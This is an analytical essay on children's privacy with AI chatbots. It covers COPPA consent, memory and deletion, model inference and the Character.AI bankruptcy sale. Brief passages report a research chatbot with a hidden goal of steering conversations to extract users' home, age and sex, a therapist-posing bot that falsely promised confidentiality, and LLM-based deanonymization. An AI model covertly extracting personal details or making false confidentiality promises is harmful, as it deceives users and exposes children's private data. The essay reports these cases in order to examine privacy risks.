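Even the companies that limited how long they kept conversations appeared to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Where a company allowed teenagers and stated no separate rule for them, the researchers inferred that it probably trained on their conversations as it did on adults'. That inference is reasonable but not certain. The paper's summary table also lists Google as offering a clear way to refuse training, which the text contradicts, and the table and text disagree about whether Amazon allowed 13-year-olds.

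The companies left out some information that would matter to a parent. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, and the researchers learned of it only from a notice in the chat window. No company explained how it stored chat histories and memories, or when it separated them from a user's identity. Only Microsoft described removing names, contact details and sensitive data from conversations before training. Google and OpenAI warned users not to type anything they would not want a human reviewer to see, but a child who never opens the document will not see the warning. Important facts often appeared only in help pages and supplementary notices. Most companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to these other documents.

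The study covers 28 documents from May 2025, and the policies were changing while the researchers worked. Anthropic had trained on consumer conversations only if the user opted in or its safety team flagged them. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless the user refused, so a parent who had read all 28 documents in May would have been out of date by the autumn. King and colleagues updated their findings before publication. OpenAI has since introduced ChatGPT for Teens, so the May documents predate the version it now gives many minors.

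### Why an AI notice is hard to write

Privacy notices for chatbots are vague partly because companies can't predict what people will type or everything a model will be able to infer from it. A bookshop, by contrast, can say exactly what data an order needs. Tao and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from text with 85% accuracy. An 11-year-old's remarks about her bus route could reveal the town she lives in. If the conversation is stored, a later model may infer things from it that no model could when her mother read the notice.

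Companies cannot fully predict what their models will produce either. A model may state something false about a person, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, warns users that it may not be feasible to correct such errors. The products also change quickly. Tao and colleagues found 3,463 edits between successive versions of the policies they collected, mainly because of product releases and pressure from regulators. Some edits weakened companies' promises. Mistral, a French developer, replaced "best practices" for filtering personal data with "good practices".

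A company therefore has to choose between a precise notice that soon becomes untrue and a broad one that tells the reader little. A company covered by COPPA has a reason to choose the broad one, because it must get fresh consent from a parent for a material change in how it uses a child's data. If the first notice already covers "improving our services", the company may never need to ask again.

Uncertainty about future models does not excuse every omission, however. When a company writes its policy, it knows whether it trains on teenagers' conversations, whether people read them and how long it keeps them. King and colleagues found gaps in companies' policies on all three points.

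### Testing better notices

Defenders of notice propose improving it, for example with a layered notice that puts a short summary ahead of the full policy. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a test in which the researcher gave 64 people a checkbox and a link to a policy, and almost 80% ticked the box without opening the link. People who saw the 451-word text directly on the screen spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it in full. That is a large improvement on 14 seconds for thousands of words, although it measures attention and not understanding. The test also suggests that most people will not read anything left in the second layer.

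Icons save even more time, but their reliability depends on who awards them. McDonald and Cranor write that the FTC had high hopes for privacy seals, which outside bodies granted to websites that met their standards. One study found that sites with the seal of TRUSTe, a leading scheme, typically had less protective privacy policies than sites without it. A seal awarded on strict terms might do better. Web browsers also gained software that could automatically compare a site's practices with the user's preferences, but most people never learned that it existed.

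A just-in-time prompt appears when the company is about to collect or use data. This could suit a chatbot well, because the company could explain what it keeps when a child mentions their mother's illness. King and colleagues agree that people may notice information more easily at the point of use. But Europe's experience with frequent prompts is discouraging. Almost all the children in the British focus groups remembered seeing more privacy messages after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Very few understood what it had changed for them, and most just pressed "agree". The company also chooses the prompt's wording. OpenAI labelled its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing sound selfish. In a survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, only 7% had opted out of training.

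European law requires notices to be in a form that children can easily understand (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026, *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*). The British evidence favours teaching over text. In the studies that Stoilova and colleagues reviewed, interactive lessons improved the awareness of 8- to 11-year-olds and changed what they did, while teenagers learned most when they could use the knowledge in a real decision. The children in the focus groups wanted to know where their data went, who kept it and for how long. The researchers could not answer many of their questions with certainty, and simpler wording would not have supplied the missing facts. Similarly, the AI tools that Anthropic and OpenAI offer for asking questions about their own policies can spare a parent the reading, but they can only draw on what the company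 has disclosed.

A stronger defence of notices is that, even if families don't read them, researchers, journalists and regulators do, and can hold a company to what it wrote. Despite their criticism, King and colleagues call privacy policies a vital tool for tracking what companies do, and could not have done their study without them. But this accountability requires definite statements that can be checked. A regulator would struggle to show that Meta had broken its undertaking to keep information "as long as we need it".

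## Whether a parent can decide for the child

A company that knows a user is 11 must get a parent's consent before it collects her data. This requirement protects her only if the person who answers is her parent and can judge what the company is asking for. Even a well-informed parent may want something different from what the child wants.

### Checking that the adult is a parent

The federal *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (eCFR) lists methods a company can use to verify a parent. Companies can also ask the FTC to approve others.

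| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form, returned by post, fax or scan | Somebody signed | Who signed |
| Card or online payment that notifies the account holder | The user had a working card | Whether the holder agreed, or read the notification |
| Phone or video call with trained staff | The caller sounds or looks like an adult | Whose parent the adult is |
| Identity document checked against a database | The details belong to a real person | Who entered them |
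| Knowledge questions | The user knows facts about an adult's past | Whether a relative answered |
| Photo identity document matched to a face | The user is the person on the document | Whose parent that person is |
| Email or text message plus a further step | The user controls an address or phone | Whether the user is an adult |

The child often starts the process by giving the company a parent's email address or phone number. An 11-year-old can instead enter a second email address of her own, or an older cousin's number.

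Knowledge questions draw on public records, such as the city where the parent was born, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021). The questions must be multiple-choice and vary, with enough options to make a correct guess unlikely. With five questions of four options each, a child who guesses has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. A child who knows her mother's birthplace and old addresses will do much better, so the rule also requires questions that a child of 12 or under in the household could not reasonably answer. The rule has no similar safeguard against an older sibling or a former partner.

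In 2025 the FTC added knowledge questions, face matching and a method called "text plus" to the list. The agency had already accepted knowledge questions, and in 2015 it had approved face matching for a company called Riyo (Winston & Strawn, *FTC Approves Facial Recognition for Parental Consent Under COPPA*, 2015). The parent submits a driving licence or passport, and the company checks that it is genuine. Software then compares the document's photo with a new photograph of the parent's face, trained staff confirm the match, and the company must promptly delete the images. Face matching probably gives the strongest evidence of identity of any method on the list.

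Text plus is much weaker. The company texts the parent, the parent agrees by reply, and the company takes one more step, such as sending a confirmation message later. The FTC modelled it on "email plus", which began as a stopgap and, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), was still available only "until the Commission otherwise determines".

A company may use email plus or text plus only if it does not disclose the child's data to third parties. Sending data to a contractor that only helps run the service does not count as disclosure. The strength of the consent check therefore depends on who receives the data, not on how sensitive the data are. A chatbot company can use text plus even if it stores everything a child confides, as long as it does not disclose it, but a drawing app that shares children's email addresses with a business partner needs a stronger check.

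None of these methods shows that an adult is the parent of a particular child, and companies have no general register to check. A 19-year-old brother can pass the face match with his own passport. The rule also requires consent from "a parent", so a company need not ask whether the other parent objects. The FTC has been more cautious about estimating an adult's age from a face, which would not even identify the adult. The National Law Review reported that the FTC declined to approve that method because it was waiting for government tests of the software, but left the applicants free to file again.

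Stricter checks also discourage real parents. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) found that guardians often do not know what verifiable parental consent is or why the law requires it, and that children tend to ask for it while their parents are cooking or driving. A mother who has to scan her driving licence before her daughter can practise fractions may give up, or enter a false birth date for her, as many parents did with Facebook.

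### Why an informed parent would still struggle

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that better notices could not make consent work. People do misunderstand privacy policies, but he held that even a fully informed person could not manage privacy one decision at a time. He wrote mainly about people deciding for themselves, and his reasons apply more strongly to a parent deciding for a child.

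One reason parental consent fails is the number of decisions. A mother with two children who each use five AI services has ten consents to consider, not counting games and school software. Citron and Waldman (2025), in *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, apply Solove's argument to parents. They cite an Iowa legislator who said parents get so many emails and notices from their children's schools that they are bound to miss some. They add that most of this work falls on mothers and that richer parents have more time for it.

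Solove also argued that harm often comes from combining data that seem harmless separately. Suppose the girl tells the chatbot on Monday that her father works nights, on Wednesday that her grandmother only visits at weekends, and a week later that her mother is in hospital. Together, these remarks show when she is alone at home. Her mother could not have judged this combination when she consented, because she was agreeing to the collection of whatever her daughter might later type.

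The harms also come later than the benefits and are harder to see. The mother sees finished homework the same evening. Years afterwards, the company might change its policy or be sold, or a new model might draw conclusions from old conversations. *Children's Digital Privacy and the Case Against Parental Consent* (Takhshid, 2023) quotes Solove and Citron's point that judging the effects of data collection requires knowing the future uses of the data. An adult who agrees for herself at least suffers the consequences of her own mistake, but if the mother's consent is a mistake, her daughter may suffer the consequences at 25.

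Parents also make decisions about schools, food and medical treatment whose results are distant and uncertain, and nobody concludes that they should stop. But before a parent chooses a medicine, a regulator has kept the most dangerous ones off the market and a doctor has usually given advice. A parent choosing a chatbot has much less of this help. Solove did not conclude that consent should be abandoned either. He called the problem a dilemma because rules that override people's consent also take away choices they may want to make, and he later proposed that companies have four duties alongside consent.

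### What parents know and what they want to control

A parent can decide about a service only if she knows her child uses it, and the Pew survey found that many parents of teenagers were unsure. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Common Sense Media survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Parents who have never seen a child's conversation with a chatbot may also find it hard to say what would worry them, so Driscoll, Chen and colleagues showed them examples.

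The researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write short exchanges between a chatbot and invented children aged 6 to 18. One instance wrote the child's message, a second wrote the reply, and a third helped remove duplicates. The researchers cut the resulting 160 exchanges by hand to 66. Four parents rated how realistic each one was and how much it would concern them. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that concerned some parents more than others. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in the bedroom without getting caught, and in another, the child just writes "I love you".

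The team then interviewed 24 parents for up to 45 minutes each. Twenty-one had a child who had used a chatbot, and 11 of those already monitored that use or had adjusted the settings. Twenty wanted an alert when a conversation raised a concern, 13 wanted full transcripts, and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often. Twenty parents worried about what the child's message might reveal, such as an intention to hurt someone, and many cared more about this than about the chatbot's reply. Ten wanted the chatbot to refer the child to a parent or to the family's guidance.

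These figures come from 24 parents recruited around a university campus or through a paid online panel, so they cannot be generalized to all parents. The researchers chose exchanges that parents disagreed about, which may have made the parents more watchful than they are at home, and they did not interview children. The study also provides little evidence about personal data, because the researchers left health conditions, locations and family circumstances out of the invented profiles. Parents did not see, for example, a child confiding that her mother was ill.

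Still, these parents mainly wanted to know what the child had asked and how the chatbot had answered, whereas COPPA's consent form lists what data the company collects and who receives them. Giving parents the information they wanted can mean processing more of the child's data. A company must store conversations to provide transcripts. Alerts require less storage, because software can check each message as it arrives and the company can delete the conversation soon afterwards.

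### Privacy from a parent

COPPA gives parents who consent the right to review what the company has collected from their child. When Congress passed the Act, that usually meant a name, an address or the answers to a quiz. With a chatbot, it can mean the child's conversations. The girl who wrote about her mother's illness had told nobody at school, and she might not have told the chatbot if she had expected her mother to read the conversation.

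Citron and Waldman argue that American law protects parents' control and calls it children's privacy. They cite research in which children aged 9 to 16 closed their bedroom doors to parents and siblings, and a youth advocate from Vermont who told legislators that she used to hide her iPad inside a picture book. They argue that children need some privacy to work out who they are and form close relationships, and that children learn to make decisions by making some themselves.

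Some children also have reason to fear what a parent would do. In a 2023 survey by the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people, 56% of respondents had wanted mental health care in the past year but not received it. Of these, 41% went without because they did not want to ask a parent or carer for permission. The respondents were aged 13 to 24 and their answers were not about chatbots, but the finding suggests that requiring consent can deter young people from getting help.

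Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Citron and Waldman cite a study in which 76% of children's online reviews of parental-control apps gave one star, but annoyed users are more likely to write reviews. They also cite research linking constant monitoring to anxiety and mistrust, but parents may watch more closely because a child is already struggling, so the link does not prove that monitoring caused these problems. Most of their argument concerns teenagers, and they accept that parental control "may make sense for some young children". Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to raising COPPA's age limit than to the present limit of 13.

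Parents may also want their children to be recorded. *Children and the Cars That Watch Them* (Bala, 2025) discusses driverless taxis. Parents generally support letting children ride in them, but want cameras inside the car that they can watch at any time. COPPA treats the parent as the child's protector against a company that wants data, but here the parent wants the recording too. Bala adds that a parent's consent may make it easier for the police to get such recordings, because some US courts give less protection to data that people hand to a company voluntarily. The same reasoning could extend to chat logs, though courts disagree about how far it goes. She notes that courts have begun to recognise rights in criminal proceedings that a parent cannot give up for a child, and suggests similar limits for data.

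Takhshid points to an older limit on parental consent in injury law. Before a child goes skiing or visits a trampoline park, the business often asks a parent to sign a waiver of the right to sue. Most US states uphold such waivers when adults sign for themselves, at least for ordinary carelessness, but most courts refuse to enforce them when a parent signs for a child, because they doubt that giving up the claim serves the child. Takhshid asks why a parent should be able to sign away a child's privacy when most courts would not let her sign away the child's injury claim.

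Agreeing to data collection is not the same as giving up the right to sue, so the comparison is imperfect. But agreement often has that effect, because consent is a defence to the usual privacy lawsuit. Legislatures can also let parents waive a child's claims. After Colorado's supreme court struck down a parent's waiver in the case of a boy who lost his sight in a skiing accident, the legislature passed a law making such waivers enforceable.

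### Consent ages and evolving capacity

European law also has parents decide for children below a fixed age. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), young people can agree to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, but each member state may lower the age to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13. A parent must agree for younger children, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent has done so. According to the regulation's preamble, preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. A helpline can therefore talk to a 12-year-old about violence at home without first asking her father's permission. It is less clear whether a general chatbot would qualify when a child uses it the same way.

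The consent age matters only where a company relies on consent. The GDPR also lets companies use data on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not outweigh. A company could therefore use the data of a 13-year-old in Germany without asking her or her parents.

Children mature gradually, not at a set age. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, requires governments to respect parents' guidance of a child in keeping with the child's "evolving capacities". Some American law also takes maturity into account. Courts can let a mature minor agree to medical treatment against the parents' wishes, and judges in custody cases may consider what a teenager wants. Citron and Waldman point out that COPPA has no such exception for mature children.

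However, a chatbot company with a million child accounts cannot meet each child as a judge can. Measuring each child's maturity would also require more data about them. A company could instead reduce the parent's access in steps as the child gets older, offering transcripts for an 8-year-old, only alerts for a 12-year-old, and less after that. Some parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed already planned to monitor less as their children grew. The researchers propose making conversations private by default and asking parents to state a purpose and a time limit for any access.

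### When a school agrees in the parent's place

In class, a child may use a chatbot that neither she nor her parents chose. FTC guidance lets a school consent as the parents' agent. The company may then use the pupils' data only for the school's educational purposes, not for its own commercial purposes.

There is a good case for letting schools consent on parents' behalf. A teacher could hardly run a lesson if 30 parents first had to scan their driving licences. A school district can also employ someone to read the contract and may be able to negotiate better terms. This partly solves Solove's problem of too many decisions, because one competent person can decide for thousands of children.

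In February 2020, New Mexico's attorney general, Hector Balderas, sued Google over its education software, which included email, documents and online storage. The state alleged that Google had collected children's data without verifiable parental consent. Google replied that it had relied on the schools to obtain consent, and that COPPA requires only a reasonable effort. A federal judge dismissed the case that year. The state appealed, but settled and dropped the appeal in 2021 before the appeals court ruled. Takhshid notes that the schools' consent also covered "additional services" such as YouTube, Google Maps and Blogger, which a parent would be less likely to expect with school email.

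She also doubts that parents could refuse in practice. Few want their child to be the only one in the class who cannot use the software, and some lessons depend on it. Parents may also be unable to find out what the school agreed to. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked Massachusetts school districts for their student-privacy records in a 2015 study, Newton asked for $5,834 to produce most of them and Lexington asked for about $2,200. The organisation could not afford to pay.

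In 2024 the FTC proposed writing into the COPPA rule that schools can consent in place of parents, and defining the educational purposes this consent could cover. It left these provisions out of the final amendments in 2025 to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education had said it planned to make to its regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the 1974 law on student records. The FTC continues to enforce COPPA under its existing guidance, so a school that signs up for an AI tutor still has no detailed rule on whether "educational purposes" include improving the company's product.

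### The case for leaving it to parents

The US Supreme Court has recognised that parents have a fundamental right to make decisions about their children's care and upbringing. The law generally presumes that parents have the maturity their children lack and act out of affection for them. That is usually true, and parents know far more about their own child than a company or government agency does. Takhshid argues that this right limits what the government may do to families, not what the law may require of companies. Courts have refused to enforce injury waivers without violating that right. But a law that barred every child under 13 from using chatbots would override parents' judgment much more than a law that barred companies from selling those children's conversations.

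The parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about how a chatbot should answer the same message. Some wanted it to refuse, others wanted it to explain the danger or ask why the child wanted to know, and many wanted it to send the child to an adult. No single rule would have satisfied all of them. Parents are likely to disagree too about whether an 11-year-old should discuss religion or sex with a chatbot at all, and it is hard to see who but her parents should decide.

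COPPA also gives parents a veto, because their silence counts as refusal, whereas most adults online are treated as agreeing if they do nothing. If the parent does not answer within a reasonable time, the company must delete the contact details it collected to request consent, and it may not collect the child's data. Before COPPA, a 1998 FTC survey of 212 children's websites, cited by Citron and Waldman, found that about 90% collected personal information but only three required a parent's consent first.

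A parent's veto is most useful when it covers a narrow question, one she can answer without predicting everything her child will type. The COPPA rule has long let a parent accept a service and still refuse to let the company disclose her child's data to third parties. Since the 2025 amendments, the company must ask for that permission separately, unless the service cannot work without the disclosure. The FTC applies the same approach to most disclosures for training AI.

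Asking parents to accept or refuse a whole chatbot is crude because it combines questions on which families reasonably differ with others on which they probably don't. Whether an 11-year-old may ask a chatbot about her mother's illness depends on the child and the family. Some parents might let the company train on her messages in return for a free service, but few are likely to think that this helps them raise her.

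## What a chatbot stores and remembers about a child

When a parent agrees to let a child use a chatbot, the company has little more than a few account details. It learns most of what it will know about the child later, from the child's conversations. How much of that information lasts depends on what the company stores and how its software uses it.

### How persistent memory works

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its parameters, and chatting with a user does not change them. Each reply depends on those parameters and on the text the model receives, called the prompt. Persistent memory is separate software that adds text about the user to the prompt. For the 11-year-old with the fractions homework, it would typically work like this:

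1. The company logs the conversation, including the message about her mother.
2. Software, often another language model, reads the conversation and extracts what might be useful later, such as "is learning fractions" and "mother going into hospital on Monday". Some systems write a summary of the whole conversation instead.
3. The system stores each entry under her account. It may also store an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning.
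4. On Tuesday she types "I can't concentrate today". The system turns this into an embedding too and looks for the stored entries closest to it.
5. It inserts those entries into the prompt along with her new message, and the model replies to all of it.

A common way to measure closeness in step 4 is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the length of each list. A score near 1 means the texts have similar meanings, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. A remark about concentration can therefore retrieve an entry about a hospital even though they share no words. Some products skip the search and put every saved entry, or a running summary, into each prompt.

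The girl sees only a reply that asks how her mother is. The decision that matters most for her privacy came at step 2, when the software selected what to save. Dash and colleagues studied that step in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), using 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) were grounded in what the user had said. Eighty volunteers can't represent all users, and children may say different things, but the study suggests that people rarely choose what a chatbot remembers about them.

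### What deletion removes

A company can hold the same fact in several places, and deleting it from one often leaves it in the others.

| Where the data are | What they hold about the girl | What deleting them removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Her words, the replies, times and device details | The transcript, often after a delay of weeks | Memories drawn from it; copies kept for safety or legal reasons |
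| Saved memory | "Mother in hospital" | The entry, so it no longer enters her prompts | The log, from which software could write the entry again |
| Inferred profile | Probably 11; anxious; alone on weekday evenings | The label, if the company lets anyone see it | The log, which supports the same inference |
| Trained model | No separate record | Not applicable, since there is no entry to delete | Whatever the model learned, until the company retrains or replaces it |

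Deleting a conversation may not delete everything a chatbot stored from it, though a parent could reasonably think it does. In ChatGPT, for example, she would also have to delete any saved memory drawn from the conversation. Addae and colleagues point out that user data can also be stored in embeddings and in caches, which are temporary copies that speed up a service. A company that wants to honour a deletion request has to trace the data through all of these.

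Data can also leave the company's control. King and colleagues note that OpenAI let search engines index chats that ChatGPT users had shared, then removed the feature after a public backlash. Amazon also exposed shared chats to search engines, though without the user's name. Courts can override a company's promise to delete data. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep chats that consumers had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against it.

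### Why one agreement cannot cover it

If the girl sends 20 messages on each of about 180 school days, her mother's one decision will cover 3,600 messages. Companion apps collect much more. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* describes people talking to the app's characters for weeks or months while the company stores every exchange. Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the service, according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). That adds up to about 730 hours a year.

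King and colleagues argue that dialogue draws out more personal information than a form or a search does, and that users may add voice recordings, images and documents. People also reveal personal information while using a chatbot for other tasks. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined real chatbot conversations and found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. A parent who approves a chatbot for homework probably does not expect her daughter to paste in a letter from the clinic to have it translated.

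Much of what a child types is about other people. A classmate whose eating disorder a girl describes to a chatbot has no account, receives no notice and cannot ask the company to delete an entry she doesn't know about. COPPA gives rights to the parent of the child who supplies the data, so the girl's mother could refuse the service or review and delete the passage about the classmate, but the classmate's parents could not.

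The company can also change what it does with old messages. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved entries to the user's past conversations. A remark that someone typed in 2024, before the change, could then shape a reply in 2025. COPPA requires new consent for a material change, but this does not help a child if the first notice was broad enough to cover the change.

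### What models infer from ordinary text

The chatbot can also hold facts about a child that nobody typed. The best-known test is *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the source of the 85% accuracy figure that Tao and colleagues cite. Human annotators, using a search engine, recorded what they could work out from the public comments of 520 Reddit users about eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. The researchers then gave nine language models only the comments and asked for the same attributes.

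GPT-4, the strongest model, matched the annotators on 85% of attributes with its first guess and on 95% within three guesses. It cost about a hundredth as much as the human work, and the annotators needed a search engine and far more time to reach the same answers. The model often relied on incidental clues. When one user complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, it named the city. The researchers scored only attributes that the annotators could infer with some confidence, so the 85% figure does not mean that a model can learn the income of 85% of people.

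A second experiment was closer to a companion app. A chatbot with the hidden goal of learning users' home, age and sex steered friendly conversations towards those subjects. Other language models simulated the users to protect real people's privacy, and the chatbot's guesses were correct about 60% of the time. A commercial companion does not need a hidden goal, because asking personal questions is part of the product.

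More recent models can identify individual people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, tests a system for matching accounts that belong to the same person, such as a pseudonymous account on the forum Hacker News and a named profile on LinkedIn. The system extracted identifying details from the text, used embeddings to find candidates, and then had a model reason about the closest ones. The first two stages resemble steps 2 and 4 of a chatbot's memory. When set so that nine in ten of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without language models found almost none.

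Neither team used children's conversations, and an 11-year-old has fewer public profiles to match. But a company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to match anything, because the account already links all the girl's messages. Matching is more useful to someone who later obtains the logs with the names removed. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, told Smalley that people tell chatbots such specific things that the text can identify them without a name.

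COPPA covers information collected from a child, so it deals awkwardly with inferences. For that reason, the FTC declined to add inferred data to the definition of personal information in its 2024 proposal to amend the rule. It said an inference may still be covered if the company combines it with data already in the definition, such as an account identifier. A label like "anxious" on the girl's account would probably meet that condition. But her mother can ask to see it only if she knows such labels exist.

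### Memory and deletion on minors' accounts

Chatbots that bar under-13s have no memory settings for them, so a child who gave a false birth date gets the settings for the age she claimed. The table lists rules the companies introduced or described in 2025, before products such as ChatGPT for Teens appeared.

| Company | Under 13 | 13 to 17 | What could outlast a deleted chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not admitted | Memory available; a linked parent can switch it off | Saved memories, which the user deletes separately |
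| Google | Admitted on accounts that a parent supervises | Personalisation from past chats launched for adults only | Chats seen by human reviewers, for up to three years |
| Anthropic | Not admitted | Not admitted | Chats flagged for safety, for up to two years |
| Character.AI | Not admitted | No open-ended chat since November 2025 | No fixed limit that would bind a later owner |

Since September 2025, OpenAI's parental controls have let a parent turn off memory without seeing the child's conversations. This avoids much of the conflict between protecting a child's privacy from the company and protecting it from her parents. But the parent has to know about the account and link it to her own, and memory stays on until she turns it off. California has since set a default for memory in Adam's Law.

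Turning off a feature does not delete the data it has already produced. When Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s, it called the change more conservative than what its peers did, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company still had the earlier conversations when it went bankrupt a year later.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

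Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. At least seven families had sued over suicides or psychological harm that they attributed to its chatbots. Its assets included the app, the AI models and the users' conversations. Two days later the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice warning the court and any potential buyer about the data.

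The notice set nine conditions for a sale, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on training models with chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). About 2.1 million US accounts had declared an age under 18, and the states suspected that the company had classified many other children's data as belonging to adults. The attorneys general also objected that Character.AI's existing limits for minors were voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

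Users received conflicting promises about privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested a chatbot posing as a therapist, it told them that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The written privacy policy said that the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration", but it allowed the company to transfer personal data if somebody bought the business. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. A child is likely to have relied on the chatbot's promise, since it came up in the conversation itself.

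In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart went bankrupt and tried to sell its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays, after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid for the list to be destroyed. In response, Congress changed bankruptcy law in 2005. A bankrupt company that promised not to transfer personal data may now sell them only in line with that promise, or after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the judge has approved it. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe*, for Oregon's justice department, that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman in the Character.AI case and that the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November.

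Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules for the sale. The company's model contract for buyers then contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old, as the opening bidder at $10 million. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that the company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder, and that the judge approved the bidder on 24 November.

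The signed contract for the failed company's sale included promises from Character.AI about user consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The contract also required a court order that would move the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", free the buyer from liability for past conversations and impose no duties that the buyer had not accepted. Saubestre told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change. The attorneys general argued that, under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the policy or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data on again without telling anyone.

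In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject those terms. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, linked to profiles and IP addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged. The coalition wanted any sale to exclude children's chats, and it also cited COPPA's requirement of parental consent for under-13s.

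Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction in early December with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million, $24.7 million of it in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts of under-18 users or any associated data. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to close it at the end of the month.

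Excluding under-18 accounts is a real concession that protects those children whatever they or their parents agreed to, but it misses children who registered as adults. If they held only 5% of the roughly 19 million remaining US accounts, the buyer would receive the conversations of about 945,000 children. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19 may also count as an adult, and the buyer would then receive the old chats. The announcement does not specify what will happen to the excluded data, and the buyer still gets AI models that may have been trained on it.

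The company has a fair argument for moving the adults' data. Many users would be upset to lose characters and stories they had worked on for years, and deleting everything would punish them for the company's failure. Saubestre's proposal, that users opt in before their data go to the buyer, meets most of the objection to deletion. Users who want to continue could do so, and the others' data would not be sold with the app. This consent would be better timed than the one at sign-up, because users would know who the buyer was. It would still not be enough for a 12-year-old with an adult account, who could opt in with one more click.

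### When remembering helps a child

Memory also has uses. If a tutoring program remembers that a pupil adds the denominators when she adds fractions, it can start from that mistake instead of repeating last week's lesson. A child who finds it hard to explain a disability does not have to explain it every time. These uses need only a small part of what a general chatbot stores. A tutoring program could keep a list of the skills a pupil has mastered, delete the conversations after a few weeks and never record that her mother is ill.

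A chatbot needs some record of earlier conversations to recognise signs of danger that build up over time. A child's message about giving away a favourite toy means little on its own, but after a month of remarks about not sleeping and not wanting to be here, it may be a warning. Combining harmless details makes it possible to notice this, but it also makes a profile intrusive. Most of the parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted an alert when a conversation raised a concern. But a companion chatbot that remembers everything a child confides may also become harder to leave, and it may keep raising a subject that the child wanted to forget.

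The need to keep safety records conflicts with deleting children's chats. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024, quoted his conversations with a Character.AI chatbot in her lawsuit. If the company and the family had kept no copies, she would have had little evidence. Regulators investigating a product also need such records. Companies therefore keep flagged material longer than other chats. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software assigns for up to seven.

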